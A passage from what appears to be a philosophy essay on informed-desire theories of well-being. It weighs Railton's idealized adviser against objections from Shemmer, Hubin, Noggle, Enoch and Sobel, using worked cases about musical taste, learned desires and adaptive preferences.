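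The simplest repair is to require that A+ be benevolent. Shemmer objects that this makes the analysis circular, because to be benevolent toward someone is to aim at their well-being, which is what the account is meant to explain. A defender could instead require A+ to have the same concern for A that A has for himself, which is a psychological fact we can describe without first settling what A's good is. But if A despises himself, A+ would then despise him too.

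Railton may not need A+ to have goodwill toward A. Since he traces A's interests to the reduction basis, he could treat an A+ who wants A dead as an unreliable guide to that basis. He would then have to explain which facts make up A's interests without relying only on what A+ wants.

### The trained ear

Even an adviser whom A recognizes and who wishes A well needs a way to decide what would benefit A. Martin loves country songs, which his father used to sing, and atonal string quartets bore him. Martin-Plus has a trained ear and loves those quartets more than any other music.

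Martin-Plus shouldn't want Martin to spend Saturday at a quartet recital. Martin would be bored, and he would miss an evening of songs. The advice model gives the right result here because Martin-Plus can take into account what Martin can enjoy. Martin-Plus also shouldn't want Martin merely to desire the quartets for their own sake. Wanting to hear music doesn't make a person able to enjoy it, so Martin would go to the recital eagerly and still be bored.

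Suppose a harmless pill would train Martin's ear overnight and change nothing else. It seems that Martin-Plus should want him to take it, because Martin would gain a great pleasure and keep the ones he has. As with the pineapple, he could easily acquire the attraction, so the new pleasure needn't be alien to him. The case would be different if the pill also spoiled the songs. Martin's love of them is a learned desire, and it is part of how he remembers his father. Martin-Plus may have lost that love himself and so not count its disappearance as a loss.

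Real training takes time, and Martin-Plus has to weigh that time against the later gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evening of songs is worth 5 to Martin, an evening of ear training −1, and an evening of quartets 8 once he has finished training. If the training takes 100 evenings, Martin gives up 6 on each, or 600 in all. He then gains 3 on each evening of quartets, so he needs 200 evenings to make up the loss. At 50 musical evenings a year, the training takes two years, and he breaks even four years after that. Martin-Plus should probably recommend it to a healthy man of forty who doesn't mind a dull couple of years, and not to a man with three years to live.

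The calculation depends on how much Martin would enjoy each evening, and Martin-Plus's own desires don't affect it. Shemmer discusses a similar case, in which A+ has developed a fine palate and loves expensive wine but knows that A would get too little pleasure from it to justify the price. The natural advice is that A should have whatever A+ wants for himself, except what A wouldn't enjoy. Shemmer objects that this relies on pleasure and well-being, which a desire theory hopes to explain. The objection seems too quick about pleasure, because a desire theorist can treat enjoyment as one of the things most people want without defining a person's good in terms of it. But if enjoyment settles every case regardless of what A+ wants, the hedonist can again ask what A+'s desire adds.

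A defender might say that Martin-Plus contributes the comparison, since somebody has to judge that a quartet heard with a trained ear is worth 8 and an evening of songs only 5. But this raises a small version of Clare's problem, because Martin has never heard the quartets with a trained ear and Martin-Plus may no longer hear the songs as Martin does. Many people enjoy both kinds of music, and a Martin-Plus who did could compare them fairly well. If the training has changed how the songs sound to him, however, his low opinion of them is poor evidence of what they are worth to Martin.

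Zhuang refers to Krister Bykvist's view that how good a life is for someone doesn't depend on how they would have felt about it if they had never led it. On this view, Martin's present boredom doesn't count against the trained life, and a trained Martin's boredom with country songs wouldn't count against the untrained one. This treats both lives fairly but doesn't determine which is better.

Alternatively, Martin-Plus might want Martin to attend the quartets because he thinks they are better music, although he knows that Martin will never enjoy them. Like Ruth's chess, the quartets would then be good for Martin on Railton's account, but he would get nothing from them. Someone who finds this unacceptable can limit the advice to things that A can benefit from, but to apply that limit they need an idea of benefit that doesn't come from A+'s wishes.

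### What could A+ justify to A?

Shemmer bases the limit on what A could reasonably accept. He requires that the advice be reasonable and that the account give a definite answer about what A+ would want. He also requires A+ to respect A's autonomy, at least to the extent that A+ could in principle justify the advice to A or to someone A has good reason to trust. He considers four readings of Railton's formula and thinks only one meets these requirements.

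On the plainest reading, A+ considers A's situation and wants A to have a certain desire in that situation. Shemmer's example is a man who dislikes bitter lemonade and is about to drink some, thinking it is gin. His idealized self wants him to want not to drink it. But he wanted to drink it a moment ago and has learned nothing since, so A+ would be wanting him to have a sudden change of mind unconnected to his beliefs and plans. Shemmer thinks this would be a crazy thing to want for someone, unless the alternative was worse.

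Railton has a good answer to this. I can want a friend to get over her fear of flying without wanting the fear to vanish inexplicably, and A+ can likewise want the man to sniff his drink and find out what it is. Railton's formula also covers what A+ wants A to seek, so A+ could just want the man to put the glass down. Shemmer anticipates the reply that A+'s wishes needn't be for things that could sensibly come about. He says that full-information theorists define a person's good by a psychological process, so the process itself has to make sense. This is a fair demand, but A+ can meet it by wanting the man to find out what he is drinking.

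A+ might instead imagine that A already has all of A+'s information. The man would then know about the lemonade, and his change of mind would make sense. But an A with all that information is no different from A+, so what is good for A would just be whatever is good for A+. Martin's idealized self would tell him to want the quartets, because the Martin it imagines also has the trained ear.

Shemmer next proposes that A+ imagine telling A only which desire A+ wants him to have. If A trusts A+, he may come to have the desire for that reason, so A+ would not be wishing an inexplicable change on him. The proposal leaves open how A+ should choose what to recommend. A+ could recommend the quartets, a religious conversion or a life of hard work, and A would adopt any of them because he trusts A+.

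On the reading Shemmer accepts, which adds the missing justification, something is good for A if and only if A+ could reasonably want A to desire it once A is told of A+'s wish. A+ can reasonably want this only if A+ could justify the desire to A or to someone A has good reason to trust. This reading works well for the man who is about to drink petrol, because someone could show him that the glass contains petrol, and A+ knows that he wants to stay alive.

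An idealized self is much less able to speak for the actual person about tastes. Suppose A has eaten only chocolate ice cream, and A+, A's idealized self, has tried vanilla and prefers it. According to Shemmer, A+'s experience caused the preference but doesn't justify it. A+ can justify recommending vanilla only if it serves something A already wants or should want. A+ may seem to meet this condition by saying that mango gives exactly the kind of delight A once got from a certain ice cream and would like to have again. But Shemmer thinks nobody can check, even in principle, whether the two experiences feel the same, so A has no good reason to act on the claim.

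Shemmer adds that A+ can't base his advice on his own changing preferences. Even a fully informed person learns what each new moment is like and may then want something else. Advice that followed these changes would give no definite account of A's good. Shemmer concludes that A+ can rely only on A's own preferences, or the ones A should have, together with publicly available information about how to satisfy them.

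On this view, Martin-Plus can't justify the ear training by describing how wonderful the quartets are. He could justify it if Martin's daughter played in a quartet and Martin wanted to follow what she was doing. Without such an aim, the trained life is not good for Martin, even if he would be delighted with it and glad to have changed.

Shemmer accepts that this conflicts with ordinary judgements about well-being. In his main example, a man in the mood for an action film goes to the latest James Bond. It is a good action film, but while watching it he finds he wants something subtler, and he has a terrible time. He would have loved a drama. Most people would say the drama would have been better for him, and his idealized self agrees. Yet Shemmer thinks that no information available beforehand could have justified the man in wanting the drama, since he wanted a good action film. Shemmer says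 we must give up either the analysis or our intuitions.

He may be too pessimistic about what the man could learn. Suppose a friend has correctly predicted the man's reactions to nearly all of fifty films. Her public record gives him good reason to believe that he will hate the Bond film, and nobody has to compare private experiences. Sobel makes the related observation that travellers ask locals with similar tastes where to eat and don't find the resulting desires threateningly alien. Martin-Plus could justify the ear training to Martin in the same way, if he had often been right about what Martin would come to enjoy.

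Shemmer would probably object that the friend's prediction matters only because the man wants to enjoy his evening, and that this brings pleasure back into the analysis. But the man does want to enjoy his evening, as well as to see an action film, and A+ can appeal to this desire as he would to any other the man already has. This reply doesn't help with people who lack the relevant desire or who want something else more.

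A track record is also useless to someone who would reject its source. Shemmer imagines a man who hates homosexuals, intellectuals and anyone he considers too sensitive. His idealized self once spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, lost the hatred, and now thinks it is the main obstacle to the actual man's happiness. Readers will probably agree. But the actual man would conclude that his idealized self had gone mad on the island, and he would dismiss other people's reports of happier lives as lies or perversions. Shemmer therefore thinks the idealized self couldn't reasonably want him to change.

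This is hard to believe, because the man's prejudice makes him impossible to persuade but no less likely to benefit from losing it. The same was true of Tom and his patches. Railton can therefore accept that Shemmer's limit describes quite well what an adviser could get people to accept, but reject it as a limit on what is good for them.

Shemmer says, without arguing for it, that his reading avoids Sobel's and Rosati's objections. It might, because an adviser who works from A's own aims and public evidence doesn't need to remember other lives or acquire anyone else's sensibilities, and Clare could easily recognize such a person. But this adviser could tell Clare only how well the convent and the stage would serve what she already wants, or what she has good reason to want. If what she wants at twenty doesn't favour either, the adviser can't choose for her.

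## How much of a person remains once learned desires are removed?

An adviser who can work only from what Clare already wants has less to go on if full information has removed her learned desires. How much less depends on which desires she loses. The alienation objection is fairly mild if the person would lose only a few mistaken desires, but serious if almost nothing distinctive of them would remain.

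### Three rules for removing desires

The simplest rule removes every learned desire. Brandt rejected it and few defend it, but people reason similarly whenever they dismiss a want as mere conditioning. A false-belief rule removes only desires that rest on a factual mistake. Brandt's own test, the survival rule, removes any desire that would fade under repeated and vivid thought about the facts.

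The false-belief rule and the survival rule can give different results. Someone may lose their appetite for sausages after touring a factory, even if they never believed anything untrue about sausages. Conversely, a desire may persist from habit after the person has corrected the belief behind it.

Suppose Helen, who is forty, has five intrinsic desires, each with an invented number for its strength. She wants physical comfort (3) and company (5), and nobody had to teach her to want either. Her strongest desire is to play the violin (9). She took it up at six because her grandmother praised everything she played, and she now plays for love of it, whether or not anyone is listening. Her parents taught her to want the big family feasts at which four generations eat together (6). She also wants a spotless house (4), because she thinks her grandmother kept one and admires her for it. In fact,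 her grandmother tidied only before Helen's visits, and Helen would stop wanting a spotless house if she found out.

Helen can live in one of two ways. In Life 1, she stays in her home town and plays in its orchestra. The pay is poor, her flat is cold and she never has time to clean it, but she has the violin, the feasts and her friends' company. In Life 2, she takes an office job abroad, with a warm, spotless flat and friendly colleagues, but has no time to play or to fly home for feasts. A life's score is the total strength of the desires it satisfies. For the survival rule, suppose that thinking about the facts would end Helen's desires for the feasts and the spotless house, but not her desire to play the violin.

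| Which desires count | Desires kept | Strength kept, out of 27 | Life 1 | Life 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All her actual desires | all five | 27 | 20 | 12 |
| Origin rule | comfort, company | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| False-belief rule | all but the house | 23 | 20 | 8 |
| Survival rule | comfort, company, violin | 17 | 14 | 8 |

Only the origin rule ranks Life 2 higher, and this hardly depends on the numbers. Both lives include company, so it makes no difference to the ranking. Once the rule removes Helen's desires for the violin, the feasts and the house, only comfort separates the two lives, so the rule implies that she should take the office job even if she barely cares about comfort. The survival rule would rank Life 2 higher only if what remained of her desires for the violin and the feasts came to less than 3.

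### What the sums assume

The sums put Helen's desires on a single scale and treat each one as either completely satisfied or not satisfied at all. They also depend on the assumption that satisfying two desires is worth exactly the total of what each is worth alone. That assumption is doubtful here, because much of the company Helen enjoys comes with the feasts and the orchestra. If she no longer cared about music, she would probably care less about an evening with other violinists. Removing one desire may therefore weaken others that the rule leaves in place.

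Another assumption is that information gives Helen no new desires. Full information might make her a keen gardener, and the false-belief and survival rules could both allow for this. The origin rule can't easily allow for it, because a desire she gets from finding out what gardening is like is also learned. A defender of the origin rule would have to remove this desire along with her desire to play the violin, or explain why learning from ideal information gives a desire more authority than learning from a grandmother.

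The sums also subtract nothing for frustration, although the actual Helen would still long for the violin in Life 2. A defender of the origin rule could argue that nobody has to learn to dislike misery, so if Helen would be miserable abroad, Life 2 should get less than the full 3 for comfort, and Life 1 might be better after all. But then the violin is good for Helen only because she would suffer without it, much as nicotine patches are good for Tom because he has a craving, and a drug that ended her longing would do just as well.

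People may want company in general without learning to, but Helen came to want the company of her sister, and of the cellist she has sat beside for fifteen years, by knowing them. The origin rule, applied strictly, would keep the general desire and remove these attachments. On this view, Helen would lose nothing if equally pleasant strangers replaced everyone she knows.

### Does it matter where a desire came from?

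According to a summary by the Mises Institute (2025), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith defended something close to the origin rule. He claimed that only "innate" needs, the ones people think of for themselves, are useful, and that government should tax and spend more to meet useful needs. The summary strongly favours his opponent, Friedrich Hayek, so it may make Galbraith's claim blunter than it was. Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961) that the only innate needs are food, shelter and sex, and that other people bring everything else to our attention. Dismissing learned wants would therefore imply that "the whole cultural achievement of man is not important". If only the needs on Hayek's list remained, Helen would lose even her desire for company.

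Hayek's reply shows that a learned desire can still be important, but not that a desire's history never matters. A want that an advertiser created to sell something does look suspicious, but there are other explanations for this, for example that the advertiser lied or that the buyer can't afford the product. If Helen's teacher had praised her only to sell her more lessons, he would have treated her badly, but she might love the violin just as much now and get just as much from it.

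In *Irrational Desires*, Donald Hubin (1991) calls a desire basic if no other desire currently motivates it, however it began. His basic desires are much like Tubert's unmotivated ones. He imagines someone who has associated taps with cool drinks for so long that she now wants to turn on taps for no further reason. Her desire is basic, and so is Helen's desire to play, although it began with praise from Helen's grandmother.

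A critic might still think unlearned desires are better founded. Everyone understands why a person wants to avoid pain, while an acquired taste can seem baffling to people who don't share it. Hubin discusses a similar idea from Richard Norman, who borrows Elizabeth Anscombe's example of someone who wants just a saucer of mud. Norman thinks this desire is unintelligible, and gives no reason to act, unless the person can say what is desirable about the mud. Hubin replies that Norman confuses understanding a desire with understanding the reason it provides. Even if we can't understand why anyone would want the mud, we can understand why someone who does want it has a reason to get it.

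Hubin adds that if "unintelligible" means that the person can give no further reason for the desire, then every basic desire is unintelligible, including the desire to avoid pain. Almost all humans share the physiology and psychology that explain why they want to avoid pain, but this explanation doesn't justify the desire. So the desire for comfort has no better rational foundation than the desire for the violin, even though far more people want comfort. A defender of the origin rule could say instead that nobody implanted Helen's unlearned desires for purposes of their own. But natural selection didn't produce them for her benefit either, and it's hard to see why a desire should have authority just because nobody implanted it.

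### Would the desire survive, or should it?

A desire doesn't fail the survival rule merely because it was learned. Hubin objects that the rule tests whether a desire *would* survive awareness of the facts, when what matters is whether it *should*.

Hubin imagines a financially naive friend who wants to buy shares in Megamotors, which is about to crash. Her desire wouldn't survive knowledge of the crash, but Hubin denies that this is why she shouldn't buy the shares. She shouldn't buy them because she wants to make money and the shares won't make any. He also considers someone whose desire to spend their life with a partner might not survive knowing every thought the partner has ever had, and a man who wants tripe for dinner but might lose his appetite after vividly picturing where it comes from. Hubin thinks these reactions show only that people are insecure or squeamish, and that the man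 still has a reason to eat the tripe he wants.

The lover example doesn't quite work against Brandt, whose test uses only publicly available information and so leaves out private thoughts. It does work against a theory like Railton's, which has no such limit. The tripe example works against both. Brandt tried to exclude irrelevant facts by requiring that a fact affect the desire because of its content, and that it not have the same effect on every desire. Hubin points out that the facts of Nazi atrocities could meet both requirements for his desire to eat dinner, though they have nothing to do with dinner. Their content might spoil his appetite, but it would strengthen his desire to oppose fascism.

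Helen's desire for the feasts might fade in this way if she repeatedly pictured, in accurate detail, how four generations of diners digest roast lamb. The survival rule would then deduct 6 from Life 1, even though she would have learned nothing that bears on whether the feasts are worth having. If Hubin is right, the number in the table reflects Helen's squeamishness and not any defect in what she wants.

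Brandt can reply that he never denied that people have some reason to act on such desires. As Hubin explains, Brandt calls an action rational "to a first approximation" if the person would do it given their actual desires and the best available beliefs. An action is fully rational only if the desires are rational too. So Helen's going to the feast might be rational only in the weaker sense. Hubin answers that nothing has shown that the stronger sense matters to her.

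Brandt gives two reasons why it might matter whether a desire is rational. People prefer to have rational desires because irrational ones cause a kind of dissonance, and irrational desires tend to make people less happy. Hubin agrees that most people have these reasons, but only because they want to be happy and to avoid dissonance. Brandt concedes that the argument fails for anyone who wants neither. If so, the survival rule has no authority of its own over Helen's actual desires, since she has a reason to care about its result only if she already wants something that depends on it.

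Hubin's argument is limited as an argument about well-being because it concerns reasons, and people have reasons to do many things that don't benefit them. He leaves open whether irrational basic desires give weaker reasons, and allows that fleeting desires unconnected with anything a person values may give none. He also accepts that a desire can be worth getting rid of because it obstructs others, as wanting to watch the late show every night might. Still, it would be odd if a desire's origin made no difference to Helen's reasons but a decisive difference to her good, and subjectivists in particular would have to explain why.

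His argument also makes clearer that the false-belief rule should remove only desires that still depend on a false belief. Helen's desire for a spotless house is intrinsic by Brandt's test, because she would have it without thinking of its consequences. But it isn't basic by Hubin's definition, because it depends on her wish to be like her grandmother and on a false belief about her grandmother. Telling Helen the truth therefore removes the desire's remaining support. If she had instead come to love clean rooms for themselves, the truth about her grandmother would be irrelevant, the desire would remain, and Life 2 would get its 4 back. A rule that removed every desire that *began* in error would be the origin rule applied to fewer desires.

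### Which desires make Helen who she is?

The number of points a rule keeps is a poor measure of how much of Helen remains. Her love of the violin may have shaped her choice of town, friends and working hours, or it may be an intense hobby she could drop without changing much else. Robert Noggle gives an account of this difference in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*.

Noggle thinks of a person's psychology as a web. A few core beliefs and desires support many others near the edge, and the influence runs mostly outwards. Some core desires, such as those for food, love, self-esteem, achievement and pleasure, are probably hardwired into everyone. Others vary between individuals, such as a commitment to honesty or the project of raising a family. When people contemplate changing a core desire, they contemplate becoming someone else, whereas moods, whims and particular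 plans change all the time without affecting who a person is. In Noggle's sense of the word, an imagined change preserves someone's integrity if it preserves the core.

Noggle does not mean that losing the core would literally replace one person with another. Events could turn him into a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi, and he might still be the same human being. But he couldn't identify with the neo-Nazi, who would reject everything he now cares about, and he would be horrified to learn that this change lay ahead. An idealized self who had considered every option from every point of view he could come to have would need to consider the neo-Nazi's as well. Noggle doubts that enough of him would be left in such a being for its preferences to matter to him.

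Noggle traces the mistake to an analogy with knowledge, on which there are ideal conditions for desiring, as there may be for believing, and each correction brings a person closer to them. The corrections start with false beliefs and missing facts, then move on to new experiences, musical training and finally a better character. The analogy fails because "what is true for you is true for me", while what makes you well off may not make me well off. Ideal conditions for belief can therefore safely remove everything peculiar to one person's point of view, but a theory of well-being can't.

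This applies directly to the origin rule, which keeps only those of Helen's core desires that come with being human, and so none that distinguish her from anyone else. If it kept all of Noggle's hardwired list, Helen would retain a desire for achievement, which the violin, chess or selling insurance might each satisfy. The adviser would have the same basic aims for Helen as for her neighbour, and its advice to the two women would differ only because their abilities and circumstances do.

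The survival rule is harder to judge, since it might remove either the core or the edge. Suppose the feasts hold Helen's family together, and she decides where to live and how to bring up her children with them in mind. Losing them would then change her far more than you would expect from their 6 points. Noggle proposes correcting only what lies toward the edge. He gives the example of Cathy, who would love a cat but wrongly thinks she is allergic to them. We can correct her belief and ask what she would then want, because the rest of her, which determines the answer, stays in place. If we imagine too great a change, he thinks, there may be no answer. It would be like guessing what someone would want after a lobotomy without knowing which parts of them the surgeon would leave.

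A desire's history can matter indirectly on this account. In a note, Noggle mentions his earlier suggestion that desires that aren't truly a person's own arise from information cut off from the person's normal beliefs. Such desires lie at the extreme edge of the web. An example might be a dog phobia that persists whatever the person learns about dogs. We may discount the phobia because it's isolated from the rest of the person, and its odd origin matters only because it explains the isolation. Helen's love of the violin also began with conditioning, but it is now connected to the rest of her web.

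Noggle admits that there is no sharp line between the core and the edge. He discusses Rosati's case of a man, whom Noggle calls Randy, who has organized his life around Ayn Rand's philosophy of selfishness. Randy's friends and family find him rude and dogmatic, so he is lonely and would like to be less isolated. If both the creed and the wish for friendship belong to his core, he can't have everything that would be good for him. He may have to give up one of them, and he would decide which by the standards in the rest of his core. Noggle thinks this decision lies between asking what would make Randy's life go better, which he compares to asking which move to make in a game, and asking what sort of person to be, which he compares to asking which game to play.

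The case is less clear when core desires rest on a mistake. Suppose a man has spent thirty years serving a faith healer who is a fraud. If only desires at the edge can be corrected, his devotion stays, and he benefits from serving the healer well. Noggle could reply that the service frustrates the man's other core desires, such as a desire for the truth or for real cures. Most people plausibly have such desires. But someone who cared only about the healer would not, and Noggle accepts in general that a person may flourish by satisfying bad desires.

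### Desires that fit an oppressive life

Protecting a person's core is most troubling when other people shaped it for their own convenience. Agnes's father took her out of school at nine, punished her for arguing and praised her for keeping quiet. At forty she wants above all to please her husband and run his household well. She doesn't want to learn to read, earn money or go anywhere alone, and she isn't unhappy. Philosophers call desires like these adaptive preferences, because people form or change them to fit the options they have. The usual illustration is the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

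Agnes's case seems to call for removing learned desires. If her good depends on what she actually wants, her husband gives her most of it by being pleased with her, and learning to read would do little for her. Her father also seems to have benefited her by crushing her ambitions early, since she now has few desires that her life frustrates. On this view, people seem better off the more thoroughly they are oppressed, so anyone who used satisfied desires to decide whom to help would put Agnes behind a graduate who had hoped for a better job.

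The alienation objection can be reversed. Agnes's wish to obey serves her father's and her husband's interests, and they made sure she acquired it. Her actual desires might seem to be the foreign ones, and an idealized Agnes without them might seem to speak for her better than she can speak for herself. Insisting on respect for her integrity would then mean respecting what her father did to her.

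This is a powerful argument against taking every desire at face value, but none of the three rules deals with it well. The origin rule removes Agnes's wish to please her husband, but it gives her no wish to read, because a desire for education is learned too. It would also remove her sister's hard-won desire to live independently. The only good things left for either woman would be comfort, company and whatever helped her get these.

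The false-belief rule does better if Agnes holds a false belief, such as that women can't manage money, because correcting it might change much of what she wants. But she may know that other women manage money and prefer not to do so herself. The survival rule has a worse problem, because it keeps any desire that a person learned too firmly for the facts to remove. The more thoroughly Agnes's father taught her a desire, the more likely it is to pass the test.

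A theorist could instead remove the desires that a person didn't form autonomously. But Helen's parents taught her to love the feasts when she was four, and she had no more say than Agnes did. Limiting the rule to what people learn under oppression would separate the two cases, though the rule would then depend on a judgement about how the parents behaved, not on what either woman would want if she knew more. That may be a sensible judgement, but a theorist who wants to derive a person's good from information and desire alone can't rely on it.

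Adaptation may not be the problem. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the typical examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. Ordinary cases support him, such as a dancer whose knees give out at thirty-five and who comes to love teaching. Her friends will admire her for it, even though she has adapted her desires to limited options just as Agnes has.

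Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences that other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal of them. This gives the right result for the dancer, who thinks that teaching is a fine way to spend her life, and it could rule out a preference that someone is ashamed of. But Agnes would probably approve of her desires, because her father taught her to. Requiring more searching reflection might change that, but the more searching the reflection is, the more it resembles the idealization that Bruckner's test might have let us avoid.

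Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, goes further and argues that adaptive preferences count against idealization. He accepts that people who adapt to oppression may attain less well-being, which is one reason subjectivists have wanted to idealize. But he argues that it is a mistake to appeal to ideal autonomy, or to any other condition, to erase or replace the adapted attitudes. He also argues that the most natural version of subjectivism without idealization can explain why these people's well-being isn't limited to fulfilling those attitudes.

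There is good reason to agree with him about erasing learned desires. Agnes takes pride in her household, and a theory on which it adds nothing to her well-being would dismiss most of what she has. Replacing her desires raises the same problem as Ruth's chess, because Agnes would be credited with satisfying wants she doesn't have. Someone might accept this and still doubt that unidealized subjectivism can count any life as better for her than her present one.

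An account of well-being that doesn't idealize desires can count a person's present desires without treating them as a limit on how well her life can go, because desires change. Suppose Agnes now wants to please her husband (6) and keep a good house (4), so satisfying both desires is worth 10. If a neighbour taught her to read, she might come to want books (7) and some money of her own (4), still care about the house (4), and care less about pleasing her husband (3). A life that satisfied all of these desires would be worth 18. Each number measures the value of satisfying a desire that Agnes has or would actually come to have, so the comparison doesn't require an idealized Agnes.

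This explanation works only if Agnes would come to want the books. If her father influenced her so thoroughly that she would always find reading a chore, then reading would benefit her no more than chess would benefit Ruth. This result is bleak but may be correct, since the damage lies partly in what she can no longer enjoy. We can still say that she would have been much better off if he had left her in school, and that he wronged her. Some of the discomfort about Agnes is surely about injustice, and a theory of well-being needn't account for all of it.

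A harder problem is that the sum rises with any new desire that Agnes acquires and satisfies. Her husband could presumably raise her total by teaching her to want to polish his boots as well. Lemaire needs some reason to prefer the books to the boots. He might say that enthusiasm for books, unlike enthusiasm for boots, grows and leads to further interests, which is often true. But if Agnes became passionate about boots, a theory that counts only the strength of her attitudes would give him no grounds to object.

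### Which rule leaves someone Helen would recognize?

Of the three rules, the false-belief rule represents Helen best, provided it removes only desires that a mistake still supports. She could accept its result without changing her mind about anything else. If someone showed her a photograph of her grandmother's kitchen, she would stop dusting of her own accord, so Helen-Plus would only be anticipating a change Helen would make herself. Helen would have no such reason to accept Helen-Plus's view of the violin under the origin rule, or of the feasts if picturing digestion had removed Helen-Plus's desire for them.

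The rule doesn't guarantee that much of a person will remain, however. Helen keeps 23 of 27 points because her only mistake happens to be about housework. Suppose instead that she plays the violin because she believes her dead son can hear her. He can't, and she would give up the violin for good if she stopped believing it. The rule would then keep 14 points and give Life 1 a score of 11 against 8. Life 1 would still win, but Helen-Plus would have lost what Helen cares about most. Something similar would be true of Ruth if her whole way of life depended on a belief in God and there were no God.

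Suppose what matters most to a person depends on a belief that may be false. If we correct the belief, her adviser no longer shares what mattered most to her, and if we protect it, her good may depend on an illusion. Noggle would say that Helen then faces a question about whom to become, and that seems right about how it would look to her. Helen-Plus, her idealized adviser, would be like someone who has lost their faith writing to a friend who still has it. She might be right about every fact, and Helen might one day agree with her, but she couldn't claim to be telling Helen what Helen already wants.

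## Would relying on actual desires avoid the objection?

A desire theorist could avoid Ruth and Helen's complaint about their idealized selves by holding that things are good for people because of the desires they actually have, including the learned ones. Many writers have thought this hopeless, because people want things that will make them miserable. Chris Heathwood, who defends a theory of this kind, reports that James Griffin calls the objection from such desires "overwhelming" and that Robert Adams thinks it the theory's "gravest disadvantage". But in *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argued that subjectivists have no good reason to move to idealized desires. If he is right, they must either accept the wrong answers that actual desires give or adopt a theory they can't justify.

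### Enoch's dilemma

As Sobel reports the argument, Enoch thinks that idealizing a person's desires is like putting a fresh battery in a watch. A fresh battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and a fresh battery couldn't improve it. Similarly, idealizing makes sense if desires track a good that exists independently of them. Subjectivists deny this, so it isn't clear why they should prefer informed desires to ignorant ones.

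A subjectivist might answer that informed desires give better results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many theories could match our judgements and that a good theory needs something more in its favour. David Lewis had suggested another answer, that people already idealize in ordinary life. Someone unsure whether a move abroad would be good for her tries to imagine it fully and trusts the desire she then has. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that imagining an option helps them discover an independent fact about its value. A subjectivist can't rely on a practice that makes sense only given that belief.

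Enoch concedes that his arguments don't threaten revisionary accounts, though he doesn't say that these accounts succeed. Their defenders accept that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer a replacement that keeps its most useful parts. Sobel points out that many prominent idealizers, including Brandt and Railton, presented their accounts as revisionary, so the concession considerably weakens Enoch's conclusion. But it gives no reason to adopt any particular reform. Even if Brandt may redefine "good", Sennett can still ask why facts should have authority over desires when drugs don't.

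Enoch also argues that subjectivists start with a reason to favour actual desires. Railton's thought that a person's good must engage them is about the actual person, not their ideal adviser. Enoch suspects that nobody would idealize if actual desires gave the right answers, and that idealizers are patching a theory whose original appeal did not come from idealization. This is very close to Ruth's complaint, since the intuition that attracts people to subjectivism seems to count against letting Ruth-Plus decide what is good for Ruth.

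### Sobel's reply

Sobel answers that idealization tracks an independent fact, but not one about anyone's good. His ice-cream test aims only to show the taster what each flavour is like, and the designers can run it double-blind, with no view about which flavour the taster ought to prefer. Information about a career or a marriage similarly shows a person what the option would be like, and her desires then settle whether it is good for her. Sobel adds that someone rigging a theory to reach convenient answers would be unlikely to choose an idealization whose results are so hard to discover.

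Sobel also explains why an accurate picture should matter to a subjectivist. If a woman is wrong about what marriage to her high-school sweetheart would be like, her desire is in a sense for the marriage she imagines, not the real one. Sobel allows that we can still sensibly say she wants to marry her sweetheart. But a desire that survives an accurate picture responds to the thing itself, and he thinks this is what people mean by what they "really" want.

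Sobel thinks Enoch has misread the alienation intuition. A parent who tells a child to try some food because she might like it is pointing to a connection between the food and the child, although the child doesn't yet want it. Actual desires can also be alien to the person who has them. Enoch criticizes even Hubin and Noggle for privileging some actual desires, such as intrinsic ones or those a person identifies with, without explaining why the others don't count. So the starting point Enoch gives subjectivists grants Tom's hated craving for cigarettes the same standing as any desire he is glad to have, which seems a poor way to keep his good from being alien to him.

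In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel, Enoch again argues that philosophers who explain value in terms of people's responses rarely let all the actual responses count.

Sobel seems to have found a reason to idealize that a subjectivist can accept, but it justifies less idealization than full-information theorists need. Ruth has kept the Sabbath since childhood and knows well what it is like. Unless she is wrong about something that matters to her in it, such as whether God commands it, her desire is already for the Sabbath as it is. Experience of chess might lead Ruth-Plus to lose interest in the Sabbath, but it wouldn't show that Ruth had misunderstood it. A cellist likewise learns nothing about what playing is like from facts about how she came to love the cello. Sobel's reason applies much better to the woman with the sweetheart than to Ruth or the cellist.

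It also supports ignoring some desires more clearly than it supports adding others. If the woman's desire isn't for the real marriage, we have a reason not to count it in the marriage's favour. But it doesn't follow that something she has never wanted is good for her just because she would want it if she knew more. The parent's advice is convincing because the child can taste the food and may enjoy it, whereas Ruth could play chess for years and still not care about it.

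### Which idealized self?

Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes, argues that there are many ways to idealize a person and that we can choose between them only by their results. But judging the results requires an independent standard, which a subjectivist doesn't have. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams requires only that the person have no false beliefs, Lewis requires accurate powers of imagination, and Railton's A+ has unlimited knowledge. So one person could have three idealized selves who want different things for her.

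Sobel replies that we can be guided by which procedure gives a more accurate picture. This explains why an ice-cream tester should clean the taster's palate, and it is a reason to prefer Lewis's requirement to a bare list of true propositions. But it doesn't help us choose between equally accurate procedures, such as showing Clare-Plus the convent before the stage or after it. If the order changed her advice without making her misunderstand anything, Sobel's reply would give us no reason to prefer either version of her. Counting only the advice on which all the versions agree would again leave gaps in choices like Clare's.

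Another possibility is to let the actual person choose her idealized adviser. Rosati's later "two-tier internalism", as Sobel describes it, looks to the desires that people would have under conditions they find authoritative, at least when they are sober and aware. Clare could then say which Clare-Plus she trusts, and Ruth could reject a Ruth-Plus who has lost her religion. Unlike Railton's account, this gives the actual person a say in who advises her. However, Agnes, whose father raised her to obey, might trust only an Agnes-Plus who had first consulted her husband. And Ruth might sincerely approve of learning all the facts without foreseeing how this would change her, and so commit herself to an adviser who wants her at a chess tournament.

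### Idealizing to avoid trouble

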